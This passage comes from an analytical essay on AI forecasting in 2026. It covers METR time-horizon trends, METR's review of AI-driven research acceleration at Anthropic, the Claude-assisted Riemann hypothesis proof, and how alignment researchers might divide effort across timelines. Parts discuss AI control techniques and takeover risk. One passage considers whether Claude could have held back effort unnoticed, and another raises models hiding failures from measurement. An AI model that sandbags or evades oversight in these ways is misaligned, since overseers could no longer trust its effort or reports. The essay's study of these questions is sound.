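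That rule has a drawback, since a single year contains few models. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, or half a doubling of noise per model, so the growth between two models released a year apart is uncertain by about 0.7 doublings. The two trends differ by 1.7 doublings a year, so one year is barely enough to tell them apart. Six years of data would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.1 doublings a year, but growth might no longer be following the average pace of those years. In January 2026 the shorter window was the better choice, or at least deserved more weight than Cotra gave it.

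Some of the support for it came after her forecast. METR's first report had suggested that growth sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, points out that this suggestion was based on six data points. On 29 January, METR released a larger task set, which gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

So Cotra could have made a large part of her March revision in January, before anyone had tested Opus 4.6. She could also have made much of her 2022 revision earlier, since it came mostly from further thought.

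### Whether 100 hours was too far

Cotra's new guess of over 100 hours is close to the result of doubling 12 hours every three and a half months for almost eleven months. That calculation takes the 12-hour measurement at face value, but extreme measurements usually need to be adjusted toward the trend. Suppose the true horizons of new models vary around the faster trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. With 0.93 doublings of measurement noise, only about 22% of Opus 4.6's measured lead over the trend should be real. The best estimate of its horizon would then be about 9 hours, which would grow to about 75 hours by the end of December at the same rate.

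But she had a separate argument for expecting faster growth. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a years-long project is nearly always a collection of smaller ones. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might split a project of any size into pieces that others could finish. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without the agents becoming much better at any single piece.

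Cotra doubted that this would fully work. Projects go better when everyone involved understands the wider aim, and splitting a six-month project into parts that people can do without that understanding might take two months.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, only partly because of Opus 4.6. The three had also adopted METR's new task set, added two other models and re-examined the old data, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the time horizon he thought an AI would need to reach this milestone, from three years to one (at 80%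 reliability).

That last change shows how loosely a horizon is tied to the event people care about. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They wrote that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

In November METR published a new version of its time-horizon chart, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks was doubling every 3.6 months.

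If a working week means a horizon of about 40 hours, the faster trend was much closer than the slower one. Extrapolated from Opus 4.5, the slower trend predicted about 16 hours by late November and the faster one about 54. Forty hours is also the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and less than half of her March guess. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed the tasks and could test only public models, and the year wasn't over. But it suggests that Cotra's January forecast was too low, though by less than she thought in March.

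Most forecasters had also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters were among those who had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

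### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a trend break in 2026 came from inside Anthropic. From August to October, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

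Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

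*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

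Cotra worked at METR by then, but she took no part in the assessment and read only the redacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She argued that if AI had doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves far more.

Cotra starts from the fact that AI improves through both more computation and better algorithms. Suppose each contributed half of the old progress, and computation keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times if they contributed two-thirds of the old progress. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' work, so Cotra's rounded range of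 two to three times as much discovery takes four to nine times as much work. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She arrived at a speed-up of perhaps tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

The squaring makes this estimate fragile. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same steps give only about a threefold speed-up before any allowance for harder ideas. METR's public time horizons also don't show a further acceleration, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is about the same as in 2025. But the assessment is much better evidence than the Opus 4.6 measurement, because it covers a year of models instead of two and a half months, and because METR looked for the cause as well as measuring the pace.

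METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

### Which research agendas the surprise affected

In January Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that firing every human on the technical staff would slow progress by only 25%. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, she wrote that 10% felt about right again. Her forecast for software tasks had more than quadrupled, but her probability of full research automation, the event that matters most to alignment researchers, had barely moved because research also needs judgement and creativity.

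The November tests supported that distinction. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The February measurement therefore gave few people a reason to switch from slow research to fast research. In the earlier invented example, monitoring is a better choice than learning theory once the probability of short timelines exceeds about 23%. A likelihood ratio of 1.35 raises someone's probability above that threshold only if it started above 18%. The actual update should be smaller still, because the ratio is for a faster trend in software tasks, which is only partly evidence about when AI will automate research.

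The measurement was more informative about how to do the work. If coding takes 60% of the time in a monitoring project and AI makes the coding five times as fast, the whole project takes 52% as long as before. If coding takes only 20%, and the rest is deciding what to test and what the results mean, the project still takes 84% as long. Better coding agents are thus a reason to favour agendas that consist largely of building and running experiments, even if timelines stay the same. They also make existing capability tests obsolete sooner, which is a reason for evaluation researchers to start on harder ones early.

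While still at Open Philanthropy, Cotra had told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to use AI more and more in their safety work. She thought it was crucial to work out how people could trust what the AI systems produced, using alignment, interpretability and "control" techniques, which limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Checking everything slows the work down, but people who check too little may give the systems the power to take over.

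She also wanted society to prepare for when AI starts to automate AI research, and then to redirect as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to protecting people from later systems. A leading company has little selfish reason to do that alone, because a competitor could catch up, so everyone would need early and credible warning. She proposed that companies publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they release a product, and hoped they would report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews. She expected them to resist sharing the most informative data for competitive reasons, and Anthropic gave METR much the same reason for its redactions.

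## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was the most famous AI result of the year. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The result had almost no measurement error, unlike METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was too noisy to show much about the pace of progress.

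The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an easier version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026): the number of primes up to *n* never differs by much more than √*n* from what you would expect if each number *x* were prime with probability 1/ln *x*.

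### Checking the proof

Every year people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and almost all of them are wrong. A Lean proof can also mislead if the code proves something slightly different from the intended theorem or exploits a bug in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any such proof. Volunteers answered all four within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct.

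Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the proof without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an invalid proof.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed the same kinds of checks, as Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records. (Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI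 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.)

Forecasters don't need to discount a checked proof as a possible chance result. How much it should change their forecasts depends on how likely they already thought such a proof was.

### OpenAI's release six weeks earlier

On 6 October, OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematical results, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits to an unreleased internal model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) gives the total as 372 and reports that, according to the company, a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt.

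Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. It solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates, and OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computation, at a cost that Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated at $100 to $1,000.

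One of the October results was a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis. It showed that the non-trivial zeros lie at most 3/8 away from the critical line, and Aaronson thought this had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. Alpöge's timeline of his work starts with another OpenAI result from 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. The proof happened partly because of the October results, so the two are not independent evidence of faster progress.

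There had been a signal in August as well, when someone at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that it had unintentionally found a new result on a related question about the zeros, raising a proven lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company said at the time that it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof.

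### What forecasters had expected

In July, the central estimate on Metaculus was that someone would settle the hypothesis in the 2040s. Days before the announcement, the estimate was 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, cites the 2035 and 2050 dates as evidence that the proof surprised nearly everyone.

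These dates overstate the surprise somewhat. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that many forecasters don't keep their numbers continuously up to date. Suppose half of the forecasters last updated before October, and their dates are spread evenly from 2035 to 2055. The other half updated later, and theirs are spread evenly from 2027 to 2035. The overall median is 2035, but the median for those who updated later is 2031.

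The correction is smaller than it sounds, because even the up-to-date forecasters would have been very surprised by the proof. If the chance of a proof is the same every day, a median forecast nine years away implies a 0.8% chance in any 40-day period, and one five years away implies about 1.5%. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035 but not close to 2026.

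Claude did worse than either group. When someone asked it for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Its biggest mistake was to overlook that the question was itself evidence, since people seldom ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved in the next 40 days unless they have heard something.

A few people were less surprised. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure of such things any more. One commenter on his blog had bet that the question would be settled by the end of 2027. The bet is hard to judge by itself, since some of the many people who make bold forecasts will be right.

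### Why it helps to name a milestone in advance

By November, AI had solved so many well-known problems that solving one more was weak evidence of anything. Yudkowsky argued that the Riemann hypothesis was different because it was "the single challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign". Before the proof, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

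A solved problem is stronger evidence that AI progress has broken from its old trend if someone picked the problem in advance. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 famous open problems, and AI has a 2% chance of solving each one in a given year on the old trend and a 6% chance if the trend has broken. If AI solves a problem that someone picked in advance, the likelihood ratio in favor of a break is 3. If someone waits and then announces that AI has solved "a famous problem", the ratio is only about 1.15, because the chance that AI solves at least one is 87% on the old trend and nearly 100% after a break.

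The number of named milestones also matters, though less. If people had named ten, the ratio for reaching at least one of them would still be about 2.5.

The record of advance warnings is fairly good in this case. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, reproduces a December 2024 tweet in which Yudkowsky named the hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it. But people's memories of such warnings are unreliable. Häggström planned to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another example, then reread it and found that the problem in it was P versus NP, not the Riemann hypothesis.

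Naming a milestone in advance prevents people from choosing their evidence afterwards, but it doesn't settle what the milestone means. People had also named chess as a test of machine intelligence decades before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) compares the proof with that victory, which led to little outside chess. In 2024, Marcus predicted that methods based on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and the proof fits that prediction about as well as it fits Yudkowsky's.

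A warning sign is also of limited use if nobody has decided what to do when it appears. After compiling the proof himself, Sutherland called it "a human triumph, and a day for celebration", according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). He may have had good reasons to change his mind, or he may never have meant the remark as a commitment. An alignment researcher who names a milestone should write down how their work would change if it were reached, because afterwards it's easy to find reasons to carry on as before.

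### The market on P versus NP

With the Riemann hypothesis proved, the most famous open question is probably P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Within about a week, the price of a bet that someone would resolve it before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he also said that 5% had been too low and that he had no strong view on the new price for 2028. He said the prices for later years were still too low. He objected most clearly to the nearest date, for which traders gave a 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days.

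If the chance of a solution were the same every day, the 16% price for the first 37 days would imply about 85% by the end of 2027, and the 50% price for the end of 2027 would imply only about 6% in the first 37 days. The two prices are consistent only if traders suspected that somebody already had an unannounced proof. That suspicion had some basis after Alpöge's announcement, but Mowshowitz's complaint about the 16% looks right.

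The jump from 5% to 50% is harder to dismiss. It takes a likelihood ratio of 19, and Bayes' rule limits when one event can justify that. Let *A* be a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 and *B* the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by late November 2026. Since *P*(*B* | *A*) can't exceed 1,

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)} \le \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

With *P*(*A*) at 5%, the proof can raise it to 50% only if the proof had at most a 10% chance beforehand, which most forecasters would have accepted. Suppose they had given it 2%. To reach 50%, they would also have to believe that AI would have proved Riemann by now in 20% of the futures where P versus NP is settled before 2028, and in about 1% of the others. That is a strong claim but not an absurd one, because an AI that could settle P versus NP within 13 months would already have to be extraordinary at mathematics.

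A simpler explanation is that the old price was out of date. Mowshowitz hadn't known the market existed, and a model that had just solved 90 of the top 500 open problems surely had more than a 5% chance of solving another over the following year, even one of the hardest. Someone who had already raised their estimate to 15%, and then treated the Riemann proof as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have reached about 35%. If those numbers are right, a good part of the jump corrected an old mistake, and the new price was somewhat too high.

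Specialists also disagreed about how close a proof of P ≠ NP was. On 25 November, after another run of AI results in computer science, Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt a proof was not far off. In a December post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he saw no good approach to the problem and stood by an old prediction that he wouldn't live to see it solved.

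### What people concluded about alignment

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the stockpile isn't a bomb, but the same process might soon produce one. Häggström, a mathematician, was likewise less worried about his profession than about how much AI research has in common with mathematics.

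Their conclusion depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. The resemblance is strong in places. A new training method can be scored by how much computation it saves, and METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But training a large model takes far more computation than checking a line of proof, so AI systems can't try as many ideas. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running.

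Marcus assumes the opposite, that the success depended on things other fields don't have. Alpöge, a gifted mathematician, guided Claude for months. They could rely on Lean and the more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Mathlib over several years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing similar.

The point about guidance is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's model had produced nearly all of its October results from single prompts. Alpöge also wrote that he had steered the work to the right starting point but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The point about checking is stronger, but Marcus applies it to fields such as medicine, and AI research lies somewhere between medicine and mathematics in how easily results can be checked. In Epoch AI's terms, Yudkowsky expects the "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives everything,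 and Marcus expects the "contingent" one.

Others suggested that the problem had been easier than anyone thought. This has some support. Six months before the proof, Howlett (2026) reported in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was working on it, so it had resisted less recent effort than its age suggests. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, conceded the point but replied that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding much more efficient AI algorithms might be too.

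Snider agreed with Yudkowsky that timelines are short but thought the news was good for alignment. He considered it lucky that AI had become superhuman at research before it could act independently in the world. Claude had also behaved well. Alpöge could leave it working for weeks, and it didn't give up, steer him towards an easier problem or break into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Snider concluded that AI systems might do similarly long, patient work on mechanistic interpretability, where researchers have billions of features to understand.

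This requires both that alignment research is similar enough to the Riemann hypothesis for such work to produce results, and that Claude's good behaviour would carry over to it. The proof is limited evidence for the second. Lean would have caught a false step whether or not Claude was honest, so nobody had to trust Claude about the mathematics. Snider's best example of good behaviour is Claude's effort, because Lean can't check whether a model is trying. He believes Claude could have held back and declared the problem beyond its ability without Alpöge noticing. Claude's effort is reassuring, but only about one project that succeeded, and people might not know if Claude had held back on others.

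A commenter on Snider's post questioned the first requirement, suspecting that no robust form of alignment exists for an AI researcher to find, or that finding one is considerably harder than proving P ≠ NP. In the commenter's view, a superhuman alignment researcher might only report that what people want "isn't even a thing". The commenter admitted that this was an intuition, not an argument. The disagreement matters for Snider's case because an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would certainly help to build more capable AI, but might help with alignment only if alignment has a robust solution that an AI can find.

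### Theory and the shortage of good questions

A few days before the proof, Aaronson's wife told him their house had a water leak. He answered that many of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world within 12 to 18 months. "We should still fix the leak," she said. Much alignment work would likewise be worth doing whichever of these forecasts is right. The proof matters to research agendas mainly because it may change how quickly some kinds of work get done.

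The proof can make learning theory look worse, because it suggests less time is left, but also better, because AI could speed up the theory. In the invented comparison of monitoring with learning theory, learning theory had a leverage of 0 on the short timeline. If the proof raises a researcher's probability of that timeline from 30% to 40%, monitoring's lead grows from 0.9 to 2.2. But that 0 was based on people doing the proving. If AI does it, learning theory may produce something useful in time, and it comes out ahead if its leverage on the short timeline rises above 5.5.

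*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post from about the end of 2024, made this case shortly after OpenAI announced o3 and almost two years before the proof. It noted that alignment researchers treated theory as work for long timelines. But formal mathematics gives an AI system an unusually clean training signal, since a computer can check whether each proof is correct. The post predicted that AI would soon be so good at proofs that the main constraint on theory would be asking the right questions rather than solving problems.

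The author wanted researchers to agree on formal definitions of the things they study, so that they wouldn't have to write them when the models arrived. Each researcher was also to have a list of 100 to 1,000 questions ready to hand over. The author insisted on formal proofs for every theoretical result, because models at the time tended to hide the gaps in proofs they couldn't finish.

It gave researchers two or three months to get ready, which was far too short. A reply at the time said the period could easily last several years. The preparations would still have been worthwhile, since they would have been useful whenever the models came. After a few weeks of learning Lean, the author found that nobody had formalised most of the necessary objects, including Nash equilibria and much of computational complexity. The project soon became too big for the author, an undergraduate working alone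 whose winter break had ended.

How much AI proofs would help depends on how much of the work is proving. If learning theory would take five years and 40% of that time is proving, an AI that does the proving almost instantly would cut the total to three years, which is when the short timeline ends. If proving is 60% of the time, the work would take two years, leaving one year to use the results.

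Definitions are the harder part. With the Riemann proof, the first of Buzzard's questions took almost no work to answer, because experts had already put the right statement into Mathlib. No comparable statement exists for "this model is honest". An AI could prove a theorem that looks like a safety guarantee, and every checker could accept it, even if the formal definition left out what people cared about.

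Mathematicians have begun to offer problems anyway. One announced a public collection called Math for AI Safety in a discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post from before the October release. The collection began with more than 100 pages of open problems that Claude and GPT had generated for eight research agendas. Others in the discussion recommended the Alignment Research Center, the British research agency ARIA and a new organisation called Resolution. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, had already left academia to work on safety at OpenAI. All of this happened before the November proof, so the proof can't have caused it.

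Some readers thought that many of the available problems were either hopeless or not yet real problems. Programs are so varied that it's difficult to prove anything general about them. Decision theory needs an account of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, but saying what properties that account should have first requires philosophical progress. A working mathematician agreed, and another participant doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter. If they are right, faster proofs would produce many correct theorems that don't matter for alignment.

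AI researchers can also run experiments, where a measurement can take the place of a proof checker. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is more direct evidence for Snider's hope than the Riemann proof, since it concerns alignment itself. But it covers only failures that people had already identified and learned to measure, and the commenter worries most about failures that a clever model would hide from the measurement.

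AI systems were much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so luck could explain the model's lead over guessing but not its gap with people. The 60% is probably also inflated because it is the highest score among the models tested.

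In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reported a rerun in which two newer models scored close to chance and one below it. The rerun shows that models' judgement hasn't improved nearly as much as their mathematics, which is some evidence against the "deep" world, though the test is too small to show that their judgement has become worse.

Together, these results favour alignment work in which people choose the question and a computer or a measurement checks the answer. In both theory and experiments, writing definitions, designing tests and choosing problems become more valuable because AI can increasingly do the work that follows. A theorist can check whether this applies to their own agenda without much work. They could spend two weeks formalising one central definition, give a model the 20 questions they would most like answered, and see whether any of the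 proofs changes what they would do next.

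## Dividing alignment effort between short and long timelines

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that a project needing decades of human work still has value if AI is about to automate AI research, because even unfinished work can show the first AI systems that do research what to work on. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising. Nesov made this argument in April 2025, when o3 had recently persuaded many people in AI safety to shorten their timelines. A theorist who writes definitions now so that an AI system can do the proofs later is following it.

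People can direct an AI better in a subject they already partly understand, so Nesov wanted as much partial progress as possible before such systems arrive. The argument mainly concerns agent foundations, the abstract study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. It matters less for monitoring and interpretability, which may be useful within a few years. The argument applies even to someone who gives long timelines almost no chance.

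AI models' poor judgement of safety proposals in 2026 supports the premise that they will need direction.

### Handing unfinished work to AI

Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, thought that researchers who plan such a handover should behave differently from those who expect to finish the work themselves. Somebody has to give the AI researchers the agenda, and that may never happen if AI company leaders don't respect it. Theorists should therefore put more effort into credibility and into a widely accepted account of how their work would reduce risk. They should also build the credentials and contacts that companies will want in people who supervise AI agents, and put off projects that are mostly engineering until AI makes engineering easy. Jurkovic noted that these aims can conflict, because engineering results also build credibility.

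The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagreed about who would direct the AI. He argued that no company stays ahead for long, so if even one leading company keeps selling access, anyone can use a nearly state-of-the-art model for their own agenda. Theorists would then mainly need to be good at using AIs to do research. Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies control the computing power, and would keep more of it for themselves once AI could speed up their research. Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop selling their best models once those became very useful for cyberattacks, and that a 90-day lead would matter much more if progress accelerated. Wentworth doubted that every company would withhold its best models, or that alignment research would need much computing power.

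Both sides have turned out partly right. The public can now use far stronger models than in early 2025, but OpenAI produced its hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026 with a model it hadn't released. A theorist with a list of questions for that model would have needed someone at OpenAI to ask them.

Other readers doubted that anyone should trust an AI with this work. The plan seems to assume a system that is capable enough to do the research but has no harmful aims. Relying on that assumption is risky in abstract theory, where errors are hard to spot. One reader concluded that it is most valuable to prepare ways of verifying an approach and evidence about whether it can work, which favours starting with the hardest part of a problem.

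A reader who posts as Charbel-Raphaël thought that short timelines still make slow research about ten times less useful. Work on theory takes time away from work on existing models or policy. Current theory may be on the wrong track, and handing it over could then entrench bad ideas. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on slow research would like a reason to continue.

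In the invented comparison of monitoring with learning theory, a handover that preserved a tenth of learning theory's long-timeline leverage would raise its short-timeline leverage from 0 to 0.7. At a 30% chance of short timelines, its expected value would rise from 4.9 to 5.1, still below monitoring's 5.8. Learning theory would overtake monitoring only if the handover preserved more than 43% of its long-timeline leverage. At a 50% chance, even preserving all of it would only produce a tie. So even if Nesov is right that slow research keeps some value, the next researcher may still do more good elsewhere.

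### Which timeline offers more leverage

Nesov and Charbel-Raphaël disagreed about leverage, the good that a unit of work does if a given timeline is the true one. Many people think work has more leverage under short timelines. If AI automates AI research soon, few people will have worked on safety by then, so each person's work matters more. The risk is probably also higher, so there is more of it to reduce. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that the near future is easier to predict. Someone who wrongly prepares for short timelines also has time to make a new plan, while someone who wrongly prepares for long ones may not.

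Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well:

$$\text{value of the work} = \text{reduction in takeover risk} \times \text{value of a future without takeover}$$

Taylor and MacAskill compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later dates give people more time to gather money, researchers and knowledge. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. With later automation, AI progress would probably also be slower once AI started to automate the research, so institutions could respond better. But authoritarian governments would be more likely to control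 the most advanced AI.

They each estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values, and avoiding serious mistakes in how people reflect on their values or reconcile them with other people's. Taylor's product was 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's was 0.044 and 0.068. Taylor's estimates were roughly four to five times MacAskill's, but both gave 2035 a higher value than 2027, Taylor by 29% and MacAskill by 54%.

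Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that world. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may well meet this condition. Funders are less likely to, because large sums take time to spend well. Forethought tentatively favours a focus on 2045 for people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, because their work is wasted if AI takes over, which is less likely on long timelines.

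Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have put these estimates in the opposite order on a different day. Their earliest date is now only a year away, which is too soon for most new projects. Their note is more useful for the factor it adds to the calculation than for its figures.

### Broad timelines

Ord (2026) argued in *Broad Timelines* that people shouldn't settle on either short or long timelines, because experts disagree too much and are each very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, and his forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task peaks in 2028. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years.

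Ord gives the example of a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps 80% of its value. When someone's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it would still be their best option about half the time after considering them. He thinks governments prepare too little for transformative AI arriving early, but that people in AI safety may neglect slow projects such as founding a research field.

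Ryan Greenblatt replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thought that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes sooner. Another reader doubted that the field was hedging enough against early AI, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if time were short.

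By these numbers, a five-year project keeps 80% of its value on Ord's forecast and 50% on Greenblatt's, though they are forecasting slightly different events. That 1.6-fold difference is often smaller than the difference between a person's best and second-best projects. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says that losing 20% or even 50% hardly matters if the slow project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. He is right, but people can easily overestimate the impact of a project they already want to do. Greenblatt's point about transfer is the stronger objection because it applies even if you accept Ord's probabilities.

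Delaney, who agrees with Ord about uncertainty, suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timelines. That would be early 2029 for Kokotajlo and around 2033 for Ord. Delaney admits that this is very simplistic, since a single date ignores the rest of the distribution. A field can do better by preparing for several dates. In the interview, Ord recommends that people specialise, so that somebody is working on each plausible timeline and no individual has to hedge against all of them.

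### A rule for dividing the field

A simple model gives a rough idea of how many people should work on each timeline. Suppose that *N* researchers divide themselves between an agenda that pays off only on short timelines and one that pays off only on long ones. Assume that each doubling of the people on an agenda adds the same amount of progress, so that returns grow with the logarithm of their number. Let *p* be the probability of short timelines, and let *a* and *b* be the leverage of work on the short and long timelines. The expected value is then

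$$V = p\,a\ln n_S + (1-p)\,b\ln n_L$$

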